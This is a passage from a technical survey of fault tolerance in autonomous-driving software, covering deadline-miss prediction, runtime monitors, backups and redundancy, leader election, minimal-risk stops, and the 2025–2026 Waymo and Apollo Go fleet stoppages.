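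AUTOSAR can detect that a program is late, but it gives developers little help in making the program run on time. It met only two of the nine scheduling requirements, while ROS 2 met five. For example, AUTOSAR has no built-in way to run a function at a fixed period, so developers have to build one from operating-system timers.

### Predicting a missed deadline

Ordinary deadline supervision raises an alarm only after the deadline has passed. In the braking example at the end of the previous section, the backup would have needed the warning 90 ms earlier.

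*Deadline Miss Early Detection Method for DAG Tasks Considering Variable Execution Time* (Toba and Azumi, 2024) describes a way to get early warnings of missed deadlines by checking when each callback starts. Suppose the last callback before the brakes must finish by 100 ms. It takes 15 ms in 72% of runs, 20 ms in 18%, 25 ms in 8% and 30 ms in 2%. If it starts by 70 ms, it always finishes in time. If it starts at 78 ms, it has 22 ms left and finishes in time in 90% of runs. Engineers choose the lowest chance of finishing in time that they will accept. A start at 78 ms raises an alarm if they require 95%, but not if they require 90%.

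The same calculation works further back in the chain. If a callback starts at time $t$, the callbacks from there to the brakes take $X_1, X_2, \dots$, and their messages take $c$ in total, the software raises an alarm when

$$P\left(t + c + \sum_i X_i \le D\right) < p$$

where $D$ is the deadline and $p$ is the required chance of meeting it. Suppose the callback before the last one takes 10 ms in 80% of runs and 20 ms in the rest, and its message takes 5 ms. If it starts at 60 ms, the chance of meeting the deadline is about 93%. With a 95% requirement, the alarm now comes 40 ms before the deadline instead of 22 ms.

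Real driving software also has timers and limits on how old data may be, so a delayed result can arrive too late to be used. The method therefore identifies which run of each callback contributes to which control command over one full cycle of the timers, which is 300 ms for timers with periods of 30, 50 and 100 ms. For 100 callbacks, about as many as Autoware has, calculating all the thresholds took at most 40 seconds. Engineers run this calculation before the car drives, so on the road the software only compares each start time with a stored value.

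Toba and Azumi tested the method by simulating randomly generated callback graphs on eight processor cores, with run times modeled on Autoware's.

| Required chance of meeting the deadline | Average warning | Distance at 17.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 301.8 ms | 5.4 m |
| 99% | 229.0 ms | 4.1 m |
| 95% | 198.0 ms | 3.5 m |
| 90% | 183.4 ms | 3.3 m |

The 100% setting gives the same results as an older method by Yano and Azumi, which assumes that every callback takes its longest possible time. This setting gave the earliest warnings, but many of them were false. Lower settings raised far fewer false alarms. At 99%, the method still predicted nearly every missed deadline, while at 90% it failed to predict up to 5% of them. Even at 90%, the average warning time was twice the 90 ms needed in the braking example, but the average doesn't show how many warnings came too late.

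False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in a car than in these simulations. Toba and Azumi deliberately overloaded the simulated processors to produce enough missed deadlines to study. Suppose a car produces ten results a second and misses one deadline in 100,000, and the detector wrongly raises an alarm for 0.1% of the results that would have been on time. That car would have about 36 false alarms an hour but only about one real miss every three hours.

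Like many of the probabilistic bounds in the previous section, the method assumes that run times are independent, so the alarm can come too late at a crowded junction. Thresholds that change with the scene might help. A 2026 paper by Toba, Baruah and Azumi introduces varying thresholds, but Yano and Azumi still consider choosing the best moment for the alarm an open problem. They also want a version that uses little computing time and connects directly to the car's backup.

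A neural network can start on time and then stall on the GPU, which a check of start times alone would miss. In *Deadline-Guarded Edge Inference with FPGA Preemption*, Chen, Chen and colleagues monitor a network's progress while it runs to predict whether it will miss its deadline.

### Monitors that misjudge the road

Most programs that estimate a position also estimate their own error, which a monitor can check. Harder and colleagues' car normally uses a position estimated from both satellite and motion readings. In one run, the estimated error of that position rose just above the 35 cm limit while the satellite receiver's own error estimate stayed below 1 cm, so the software switched to the receiver. This check works only if the error estimate is right, and a receiver that picks up signals reflected off buildings can report a small error when its position is wrong.

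Software can also filter out wrong readings by waiting for several that agree. After overtaking, the race car may return to the inside line only when it is at least 30 m ahead of its opponent. In one race, the perception system repeatedly placed the opponent safely behind when it was still in front. The software therefore waits until at least $n$ of the last $k$ readings confirm the gap. If each reading independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, at least four out of five are wrong in about one case in 2,200. But at ten readings a second, four correct readings span at least 0.3 s.

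A monitor can also check the planned path. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* (Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević) studies a common design with two channels. The main channel plans a path, and a simpler one uses sensor data to compute the free space where the car can safely drive. A checker passes the path on only if it lies entirely inside that space.

The monitoring channel is simpler than the main channel so that engineers can verify it more thoroughly, but it also measures the road less precisely. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide has to pass through a 2.4 m gap beside a parked van. The main channel subtracts 0.2 m for measurement error, which leaves 2.2 m, so it plans a path through the gap. The monitoring channel subtracts 0.7 m, which leaves 1.7 m, so it rejects this safe path.

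A false alarm can itself be dangerous. If the car brakes hard whenever the checker rejects a path, the driver behind may be caught by surprise and run into it. Smaller margins would reduce false alarms, but the checker might then accept unsafe paths.

Mehmed and colleagues instead send the monitor's free space to the planner, which may use only the area that both channels mark as free. In the example, the planner can rule out the gap from the start because it is too narrow in the monitor's free space, so the car can change lanes early or slow down gently. The ride may be less comfortable, but the checker no longer rejects the path for this reason. A faulty monitor can't make the planner use an area that the main channel marks as blocked, because taking the overlap of the two areas can only shrink the free space, but it can still leave the planner with no path.

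A computer-checked proof shows that the design prevents these false alarms, assuming that no more than one part fails at a time. The proof treats paths and free space as abstract objects, so it does not establish how accurate the monitor's view must be. It also assumes that the two channels exchange their data on time. If the planner receives the monitor's free space 200 ms late, a braking car ahead may already have moved into the planned path, and the checker will reject that path.

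## Restarting a component or handing over to a backup

When a monitor reports a failure, the car can restart the failed program, hand its work to a backup, or stop. A restart needs no extra hardware, and it often works because many crashes come from a rare combination of timing and input that soon passes. Until the program is running again, the rest of the software has only old results from it, or none.

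### What a restart loses

The program that turns raw camera data into color images processes each frame separately, so its first image after a restart is as good as later ones. A restarted tracker needs data from several sweeps before it can estimate speed accurately. Suppose it receives a lidar sweep every 100 ms, and each position it measures is typically off by 0.2 m. Two sweeps after a restart, its estimate of a pedestrian's speed is typically off by 2.8 m/s, twice walking speed. After a full second of tracking, the error drops to about 0.3 m/s. The restarted tracker also has no record of a child who walked behind a parked van just before the tracker crashed.

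The tracker can save its list of objects for the restarted program to load. A list of 100 objects is perhaps 20 kB, far less than a 1.8 MB lidar sweep, so the tracker can save it after every sweep. If it saved the list only once a second, an oncoming car at 15 m/s could be up to 15 m from its saved position. The saved list may also contain the error that caused the crash, in which case the program will crash again as soon as it loads the list. The supervisor should therefore try the saved list once and start with an empty one after a second crash.

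The program can also rebuild its list by processing stored sensor data again. New sweeps keep arriving while it does so. If it replays $n$ sweeps, needs a time $C$ for each, and a new sweep arrives every $P$, it catches up after

$$\frac{nC}{1 - C/P}$$

If a component has ten stored lidar sweeps to process and new ones arrive at 10 Hz, it takes 1.5 s to catch up at 60 ms of processing per sweep and 4 s at 80 ms.

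### Moving programs between computers

Restarting a program on the same machine does not help if the machine has failed. *Resilience through Automated Adaptive Configuration for Distribution and Replication* (Stoller, Jayasankar and Liu, 2025) describes an algorithm that works out in advance where each program should run after any expected series of computer crashes. Its inputs include how many processor cores each program uses, whether it starts quickly enough, and whether it still works correctly after missing some events.

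They applied the algorithm to a model of Autoware on small four-core computers, as a calculation only, without a car or running driving software. In the model, perception needs two cores and can't simply resume after a crash, because it would lose the history it uses for tracking and prediction. Localization, planning, control and the vehicle interface need one core each and can resume. The algorithm therefore keeps a copy of perception on a second computer and starts the other components afresh where there is room.

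| | Before the crash | After computer 1 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | Control, vehicle interface, perception (active) | |
| Computer 2 | Planning, localization, perception (backup) | Localization, vehicle interface, perception (active) |
| Laptop | | Planning, control |

The laptop is needed because one full set of programs requires six cores and the surviving computer has four. In another version of the model, a smartphone gives driving directions to a person, who takes over the steering and pedals. Neither arrangement would suit a driverless car, so a manufacturer would need either a larger second computer or a reduced version of the software that fits on a small one.

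Moving programs between computers can save hardware. To tolerate the failure of up to two of three computers, a fixed arrangement needs a copy of a critical program on all three. If the software can create a new copy after each crash, two copies are enough, as long as the new one is ready before the next computer fails. The search for suitable arrangements took about 11 seconds for three computers and 22 minutes for five, but engineers would run it before the car drives.

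The model simplifies what it means to resume. Autoware's localization starts from its last position estimate, so a restarted copy has to obtain that estimate. A planner that restarts halfway through a lane change may plan a return to the original lane. Stoller and colleagues also assume that all five components start fast enough. They leave how long a takeover takes to future work, although in a car that time determines whether the plan is useful.

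### Cold, warm and hot standby

A backup takes over faster if more of it is already running. Engineers distinguish cold, warm and hot standby, although they draw the line between warm and hot in different places. The times below are for a hypothetical perception program that takes 5 s to start and another 1 s to rebuild its list of objects. It receives ten sweeps a second and processes each in 60 ms, and a selector checks every 20 ms which copy to use.

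| Standby | Before the failure | After the failure | Takeover | Distance at 17.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Program not running | Start it and rebuild the list | 6 s | 107 m |
| Warm | Program loaded, receives the active copy's list | Process the next sweep | Up to 160 ms | 2.9 m |
| Hot | Program processes every sweep | Switch to its output | Up to 20 ms | 0.4 m |

The times in the table don't include the time needed to detect the failure. With the 300 ms watchdog from the previous section, a hot standby takes over after 320 ms and a warm one after 460 ms, so the choice between them matters less than it appears to from the table. A cold standby is too slow for any component the car needs to steer or brake.

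Perception in the Autoware model has a warm standby. One copy does the work and sends its changes to the other, which is called passive replication. If the active copy crashes before it sends the latest changes, the backup is one sweep behind. In active replication, every copy processes the same input, as in a hot standby. The copies stay identical only if the program is deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same output. Neural networks on GPUs often aren't deterministic, because the GPU may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference can put a detection above the tracker's threshold in one copy and below it in the other.

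The race car of Harder and colleagues uses two satellite receivers as a hot standby for its position estimate. When the software switches to them, as in the run described in the previous section, it picks the one that reports the smaller error. The normal estimate, which also uses motion sensors, arrives 100 times a second. The receivers give only 20 positions a second, so at 150 mph the car travels 3.4 m between readings instead of 0.7 m. The car slows down after the switch. The normal estimate and both receivers use satellite signals, so interference could affect all three.

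A standby can also fail before it is needed. A monitor can detect this quickly in a hot standby by checking its output continuously. A cold standby may be broken for months without being noticed, so the car has to start it regularly to test it.

### When two computers disagree

A computer can also fail by sending wrong commands instead of stopping. A second computer that does the same calculation can expose the error. But if one computer's command is to steer 2° left and the other's is to steer 2° right, the comparison shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Averaging the two commands would steer the car straight ahead, possibly into the obstacle that both were meant to avoid.

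One solution is to build each computer so that it can check itself. *Computer-aided design of fault-tolerant hardware architectures for autonomous driving systems* describes a design with two computers on separate power supplies. Each computer processes its input on two microcontrollers and compares the results. If they differ, that computer switches itself off and the other continues, so there is no need to identify which microcontroller was wrong. This takes four microcontrollers, compared with three for a majority vote, but if all three are in one computer, the car depends on that computer's power supply and housing.

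In triple modular redundancy, three channels each do the whole driving task, from sensor data to steering and braking commands, and voters select the majority result. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the voters behave in a design for highway driving.

| Outputs from the three channels | Action |
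|---|---|
| All agree | Use the agreed output |
| Two agree, the other differs or is silent | Use the agreed output |
| All differ | Start a stored emergency maneuver |
| Two differ, the other is silent | Start a stored emergency maneuver |
| Only one channel has an output | Use that output |
| All are silent | Start a stored emergency maneuver |

The car can lose one channel and finish its trip. Two identical voters run in parallel, so the vote doesn't depend on a single device either. The risk comes when only one channel produces an output, because the voters pass it on with nothing to compare it against, and the car follows it even if it is wrong. Starting the emergency maneuver would be safer in that case, unless the maneuver, which can't respond to new obstacles, is more dangerous than the unchecked channel.

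Voting needs enough independent sources. Harder and colleagues ruled out voting between sensors because their car had too few and the racing rules forbade adding more.

### A third computer started on demand

Three complete computers are expensive, and the third is needed only when the other two disagree. *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stoffel, 2025) runs each application on two computers and starts it on a third only if their results differ.

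After every input, each of the two computers calculates a hash of its result, a short code that changes if any part of the result changes. Voters on the computers compare the hashes. If they differ, the backup computer starts the application, processes stored inputs from before the disagreement and produces its own hash. The computer whose hash doesn't match the backup's is faulty. The backup then replays recent inputs to bring its copy up to date and takes over the faulty computer's work, so the car again has two results to compare.

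The backup computer is meant to make up for chips that are powerful enough to run neural networks but lack the highest safety rating for random hardware faults. ISO 26262 lets engineers combine two lower-rated parts to meet a higher requirement. Because the backup is a general-purpose computer, it can back up more than one application.

Stoffel tested the system on a bench and in a heavy long-haul truck, where handling a fault took up to 3.2 s. At 17.9 m/s the vehicle travels 57 m in that time. The earlier example of a bend allowed only 1 s, so the car needs a safe way to drive while the system handles the fault. It could follow the last path on which both computers agreed, if that path is long enough and the road ahead stays clear.

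Comparing hashes also requires results that match to the last bit, because a path that differs by even a hundredth of a millimeter produces a different hash. The method therefore suits identical copies of a deterministic program, and it can't detect a programming mistake that both copies share.

### Identical copies and diverse channels

Running an identical copy of a program on another computer protects against a broken chip or a loose cable, but provides little protection against a mistake in the program. Suppose a tracker has room for 500 objects and crashes when a crowded square produces 501. The copy receives the same sensor data and crashes at the same moment. Restarting either one doesn't help until the car has left the square.

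Voting can lose most of its benefit if even a small share of failures affect all channels at once. If each of three channels has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a wrong output on a trip, and the failures are independent, two or more channels are wrong on about three trips in a million. If one in 20 of those failures instead affects all three channels, the rate rises to about 53 trips in a million. On nearly all of those trips, the channels give the same wrong output, so the voters pass it on.

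Developers can reduce this risk by building each channel with different sensors, algorithms or teams. The channels then tend to disagree even when nothing is broken. For example, one planner may pass a cyclist on the left while another waits behind, and both plans are safe. The voters in the design by Drago and colleagues therefore accept outputs that are similar but not identical, and their model includes disagreement between healthy channels as a possible cause of an emergency stop.

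"Similar" is hard to define. If the voters treat paths within 0.3 m of each other as similar, and three channels place the car 0, 0.25 and 0.5 m from the lane's center, the middle path is similar to both of the others, but those two aren't similar to each other. A wider tolerance prevents needless stops but lets larger errors through. Channels that plan different maneuvers may never agree within any tolerance narrow enough to be useful.

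Diversity also costs more because the developer has to design, test and maintain several driving systems. Schorn (2021) describes every such design as a trade-off between how much redundancy and diversity it has and what the manufacturer can afford.

A cheaper form of diversity is to give the channels different jobs. One drives, another checks its path, and a simpler one can only bring the car to a stop. The checker, described in the previous section, avoids the problem of healthy planners that disagree because it tests whether a path is safe, not whether it matches a path of its own. *System Architecture and Application-Specific Verification Method for Fault-Tolerant Automated Driving System* (Mehmed, Steiner and Antlanger) uses similar checks to coordinate two or more complete driving systems.

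These designs differ in what happens when a part fails. Drago and colleagues model one in which a single monitor checks both the main system and the backup. If either fails, the other stops the car. In another design, the main system and the backup each have their own checker, and the car keeps driving if only the backup fails. If the main system then fails too, only the stored maneuver is left to stop the car. Stopping whenever the backup fails strands more cars, but it still seems the better rule when no driver is on board, unless the car can restart the backup within a few seconds.

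For ordinary streets, a main driving system with a simpler backup looks more practical than three full systems that vote. Voting has a clear advantage where an unplanned stop is dangerous, such as in a long tunnel or on a highway without a shoulder.

### Two leaders or none

A car with a main computer and a backup needs a way to decide which one is in control. Suppose the two exchange heartbeats over a single cable, so a crash of one computer looks the same to the other as a broken cable. If the backup takes over whenever the heartbeats stop, a broken cable leaves both computers in charge, and both may send commands to the steering. If each computer instead stops sending commands whenever it stops receiving heartbeats, a crash of either one leaves neither in charge.

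A procedure that picks a single computer is called a leader election. *Heartbeat Bully*, by Johansson, Rågberger and colleagues, for example, describes one for industrial controllers in which every computer has a different priority.

1. The leader sends a heartbeat to all the others at a fixed interval.
2. A backup that hears nothing for two intervals suspects that the leader has failed.
3. That backup sends a message asking every computer with a higher priority to answer.
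4. If one answers, the backup withdraws, and the computer that answered continues the election.
5. If none answers within another two intervals, the backup becomes the leader.

A takeover therefore needs about four heartbeat intervals from the last heartbeat. At 20 ms per interval, that is 80 ms, in which a car moving at 17.9 m/s travels 1.4 m. The new leader then needs more time to produce its first command. But with intervals that short, after a 98 ms stall like the one Sinha and colleagues measured, a new leader would already be in place when the old one resumed. The leader with the lower priority then gives up control, so control could switch twice in a fraction of a second.

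The procedure assumes that a failed leader falls silent, since a computer that kept sending regular heartbeats along with wrong steering commands would stay in charge. It also requires clocks that run at nearly the same speed and messages that arrive promptly and in order. Johansson and colleagues further assume duplicate network paths that make lost messages very rare. If the network still splits in two, each half elects a leader, and the extra leader steps down only when the connection returns, which is too long for a car to wait.

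In *Redundant Autonomous Driving System with Formally Verified Leader Election Algorithm*, Kambe, Kurihara and colleagues (2025) at TIER IV designed a leader election for cars that can handle any single failure, including a broken network link. They used formal verification, which mathematically checks all the behavior a model allows, to establish safety and liveness properties. A safety property means that something bad never happens, which in an election is usually having two leaders at once. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, which here is the car getting a leader.

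The election also needs a time limit, because one that finishes "eventually" could finish too late for a moving car. Kambe and colleagues report that elections in simulation finished "within reasonable time frames". Their simulated car then stopped within its lane, even on a curve, using a method designed for a backup with limited computing power. The guarantee covers one failure at a time, so it does not apply to a crash that also damages a cable, or to a loss of power to two devices.

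A third participant makes it easier to prevent two computers from both taking the lead when a link breaks. If a computer needs two of the three votes to lead, only one side of the break can have a leader. The third participant can be a small device that does no driving. The two-vote rule is why many election methods for data centers need three computers to survive the loss of one. A simple main-and-backup pair needs only two, but it depends on reliable, timely messages.

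### A switch in front of the brakes and steering

Engineers can also let only one computer's commands through. In a public design discussion, Autoware's developers describe a setup that TIER IV is piloting, with main and backup computers and main and backup vehicle control units. If the main computer fails while the vehicle is moving, the software selects the backup to perform a minimal-risk maneuver, and a switching function then passes on the backup's commands instead.

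The developers compared two ways to organize the handover for cars with other hardware. In the first, each computer decides its own action and reports that action's priority. The switch picks the computer with the highest priority, tells the others, and connects the chosen computer to the vehicle. In the second, each computer reports only what it can do, and a central supervisor decides.

The design lets each computer decide, because this method depends less on the hardware and keeps the switch simple, which makes it easier to verify. But the priorities have to be consistent across computers. If the main computer gives "continue driving" a higher priority than the backup gives "emergency stop", the main computer stays in control when it doesn't detect its own failure.

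Autoware defines only the connection to the switch, and the vehicle manufacturer has to supply the switch itself. The switch can be one highly reliable device, which the whole car then depends on, or a function spread over several devices, which again needs some form of leader election. In the voting design described above, two simple units do the switching, and the car starts its stored emergency maneuver if both fail.

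### Backup brakes, steering and power

A backup computer cannot help if the only brake actuator has failed or both computers have lost power. Stoller and colleagues include power supplies in their model because the failure of one can disable several devices at once. Brakes and steering need a second actuator, or a second motor and controller for the same actuator, with its own power supply and its own connection to the backup computer.

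*The Redundant System for Fail-Safe Operation in the Event of Malfunction*, by Yamada, Isokane and colleagues, describes how Toyota and its software company Woven Core duplicated three functions in a car that can be driven hands-free. One of them is the braking that avoids a collision or makes it less severe. After a malfunction, the duplicates have to keep assisting until the driver takes over. If that takes four seconds at 100 km/h, the car travels 111 m.

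A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, so its backup must finish the maneuver itself. The backup's sensors, brakes and power must keep working until the car reaches a safe place, which may take much more than four seconds on a highway.

Planners could also prepare for a takeover before anything fails. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most systems respond to internal faults only after detecting them, while planners increasingly keep several options open for what other road users might do. Planners could treat failures of the car's own computers the same way. If a takeover needs 400 ms, the planner could choose only paths on which the car can go that long without a new command and the backup still has room to brake. The car would keep a slightly larger gap, 7.2 m more at 17.9 m/s, which it would need only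 on the rare trip when the main computer fails.

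## Stopping the vehicle when recovery fails

When neither a restart nor a backup can keep the trip going, a driverless car has to end it with a minimal-risk maneuver, which brings the car to a stopped state called the minimal-risk condition. AVSC, an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, also describes remote assistance (2023), in which a person elsewhere guides the car without directly steering or braking it. This may let the car continue.

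### Three ways to stop

A car can stop in its lane, pull over to the roadside, or continue slowly to a safe place such as a parking lot. The times and distances below are for a car that starts at 17.9 m/s (40 mph), brakes gently at 3 m/s² and needs five seconds to change lanes.

| Maneuver | What the car still needs | Time and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, steering, its own motion, the shape of the lane | 6 s, 53 m |
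| Stop at the roadside | The same, a view to the side and rear, and a free shoulder | 11 s, 143 m |
| Continue slowly | Nearly all the normal driving software | 90 s for 500 m at 20 km/h |

To stop in its lane, the car can follow a path planned before the failure and estimate its position from its own motion. If it just braked with the wheels held straight on the earlier bend with a radius of 200 m, it would end up about 7 m from the center of its lane. Even a 1° error in the estimated heading moves the car 0.93 m sideways over 53 m, slightly more than the 0.85 m between the car and the edge of its lane. Without a working object detector, the car will also hit anything in its way.

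A car that pulls over has to check the traffic behind it. A vehicle in the next lane that is 8 m/s faster gains 40 m during a five-second lane change, so a backup system with only a forward camera can't pull over safely. The car also needs a shoulder to stop on, which many bridges don't have.

Continuing slowly requires the most software, but the software's task is easier at low speed. If a backup can detect obstacles no more than 20 m ahead, the car can't stop for them at 17.9 m/s (64 km/h), because hard braking takes 22.9 m. At 20 km/h, braking takes 2.2 m, which leaves 3.2 s to detect the obstacle and react. The main danger at that speed is faster traffic behind.

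The right maneuver depends on what has failed. A car that has lost only its connection to the company's servers can drive to a parking space, because it still has its sensors and computers, but one that has lost its main computer may only be able to stop in its lane.

### Reserving processor time and road

The programs that stop the car have to run when the others are failing. If a faulty, higher-priority program runs nonstop on their core, they never run. Engineers can have the operating system guarantee them processor time, or put them on a separate computer, as recommended in the section on sharing processors.

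Even with reserved processor time, the stopping program stalls if it requests memory that another program has used up or waits for a lock that a hung program holds. It should therefore claim all its memory when the car starts and share no locks with the normal software.

In a simpler design, the main planner attaches a stopping path to every normal path. If the planner fails, only the controller that follows the path has to keep working. But as with the stored emergency maneuver in the previous section, the car can't respond to new obstacles during the six seconds it takes to stop.

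The car also needs enough free road to stop in. Zheng and colleagues express this as a condition on a set of safe states $\mathcal{X}$. For every state $x$ in the set, some command $u$ must keep the car in the set:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X} \;\; \exists u : \; f(x,u) \in \mathcal{X}$$

Here $f$ gives the car's next state with the fault present. If the backup brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s² instead of 7 m/s², it needs 53 m to stop from 17.9 m/s instead of 23 m. The normal planner must therefore leave an extra 30 m of free road, on top of the takeover gap described in the previous section. The condition covers only the hazards in the engineers' model, so if the model leaves out traffic from behind, a car stopped on an expressway counts as safe.

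### Stopping too soon

A driver behind may run into a car that brakes hard for a false alarm. Suppose the driver follows one second behind at 17.9 m/s and takes 1.5 s to react. If both vehicles brake at 7 m/s², the driver hits the car at a relative speed of 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). If the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the driver can stop with room to spare. Gentle braking is therefore better when the road ahead is clear, but the software can select it only if it still has data on what is ahead.

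The car can also slow down at the first warning and stop only if the problem persists. Slowing from 17.9 to 12 m/s at 2 m/s² takes three seconds. At 12 m/s, the car has 2.5 s before it must brake hard for an obstacle 40 m ahead, compared with 0.96 s at 17.9 m/s. If the warning is false, the passengers lose a few seconds.

### When the fallback starts but fails

A drive can still fail after a fallback starts. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied this in a highway simulator. Each car's mission was to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fixed budget. They introduced faults into the high-level commands. A faulty command might make the car skip a checkpoint without putting it at risk of a collision.

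Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead. If any step would be unsafe or make the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Tsai and Hariri tested this monitor and others in 108 simulated drives each.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Fallbacks per drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 |
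| Checks driving safety only (Simplex) | 44% | 1.4 |
| Checks the mission's current state | 44% | 30.3 |
| Predicts both safety and mission | 73% | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked only the current state detected violations of the mission's rules, but often too late to save the mission. It triggered the fallback far more often than the predictive monitor did, but did not increase the number of completed missions compared with using no monitor.

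Thirty drives still failed with the predictive monitor, 24 of them involving a failure of basic driving safety. The fallback activated in all 30, but this is weak evidence about why they failed, because it activated more than five times in an average drive, including successful ones. Tsai and Hariri count missing or late detection as a factor in only nine failures. In the other 21, the monitor detected the problem but the fallback couldn't solve it. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the 30 failures.

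In tests without faults, the monitor also rejected 8% of good commands when it looked four steps ahead, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This irregular pattern may be chance, because the success rates in that test are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few drives per setting.

The faults in this study were wrong commands, not computer crashes or missed deadlines, so the percentages don't apply to a car whose computer has failed. The weakness of the fallback probably still applies, because slowing down in the lane is also the simplest response to a computer crash.

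### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), puts the number at 80 to 100.

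Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports in *Fortune* that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. An officer said the doors could open but some passengers hesitated to get out, as Reuters also reported. Police said nobody was hurt, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

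金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese site FintecDaily, includes one passenger's account. The car stuttered as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached customer service within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that others could not reach customer service for long periods, while the app still showed trips as normal.

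Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day. China also suspended new licenses for driverless vehicles nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. About four months later, in early August, people in some outlying districts could order rides again.

The explanations for the event come from sources of very different weight.

| Source | Explanation | Status |
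|---|---|---|
| Wuhan police | System failure | Preliminary finding |
| Customer service agent | Network fault | Told to one passenger during the event |
| Experts cited by Internet Info Agency | Broken communication links | Outside analysis |
| Industry insiders cited by FintecDaily | A safety self-check responding to something unexpected | Outside analysis |
| ifeng column | Lost contact with the cloud, which triggered the minimal-risk maneuver | Stated as fact, with no source given |

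These explanations are compatible, since a failure in Baidu's servers could have cut off the cars and caused each one to stop. But the passenger's emergency call went through, so at least that car still had a connection, perhaps a separate one for calls. A server software fault would fit the reports as well as a network outage would.

On April 2, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities were investigating and would publish their findings. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the detailed cause or what it had changed. The only official finding the article cites is the police's preliminary one.

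### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

Three months earlier, a power cut had stopped many Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco, though nothing in the cars had broken. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, including traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

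According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director testified that the cars had few problems early in the blackout but that the remote checks became overloaded by evening. The arithmetic is the same as for the lidar queue in the section on sensor streams. If 20 workers each answer one request a minute and 30 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest request will wait 15 minutes for a worker.

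Waymo's account does not include the number of stopped cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can account for several of these stoppages. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

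The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one waited 53 minutes on hold. A remote worker or a hotline can therefore be a shared point of failure, like a server.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This was possible because it could still communicate with the cars. Its planned fixes include giving cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it wouldn't help if the mobile network failed at the same time.

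In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, questions whether a car that waits in traffic for help has reached a minimal-risk condition. He argues that the industry's definition needs a lower limit on what counts. A car that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, he writes, arguably belongs in Level 3, where cars rely on a person to take over. Waymo's cars are meant to be Level 4, which doesn't require such a person.

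### One stopped car and a hundred

Some robotaxis in San Francisco blocked other robotaxis. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Treating cars as independent also affects how engineers judge safety. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) summarizes an argument by the Chinese technology site 36Kr and other local media that a stop can be the right response for one car but endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop at once.

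The failure rate per car doesn't show the danger of many cars stopping at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each car stops in traffic once every 1,000 hours, and a crew needs 15 minutes to clear it. If the failures are independent, about one car stops every hour, and a single crew is busy a quarter of the time. If the cars instead stop 100 at a time, once every 100 hours, the rate per car is the same, but five crews would need five hours to clear the roads.

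Many faults can affect a whole fleet, such as a bad software or map update, an expired security certificate, or a failed server. Duplicating the computers inside each car doesn't help if every computer depends on the same server. Companies can limit some of these faults by installing each update on a few cars first.

They can also change how the cars respond. A central program could assign each car a different place to stop, but not if the cars had lost contact with it. Each car therefore needs its own rules for that case, such as leaving the intersection before it stops and not stopping beside another stationary robotaxi, which it can detect with its own sensors.

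### The case for stopping

The industry insiders FintecDaily cites defend the Wuhan stops as a deliberate safety measure. A good argument for stopping is that a car that can't identify a fault also can't verify that its next steering command will be correct, and stopping limits how far it can travel on a bad one. Stopping also needs fewer working parts than any other maneuver. Police in Wuhan reported no injuries, even though about 100 cars stopped in traffic.

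The insiders also compare Wuhan with San Francisco, where they say Waymo's cars stopped under a minimal-risk strategy that local rules require. But Waymo says its cars were waiting for an answer, so the comparison is weak support for the claim that the Wuhan cars did what they should.

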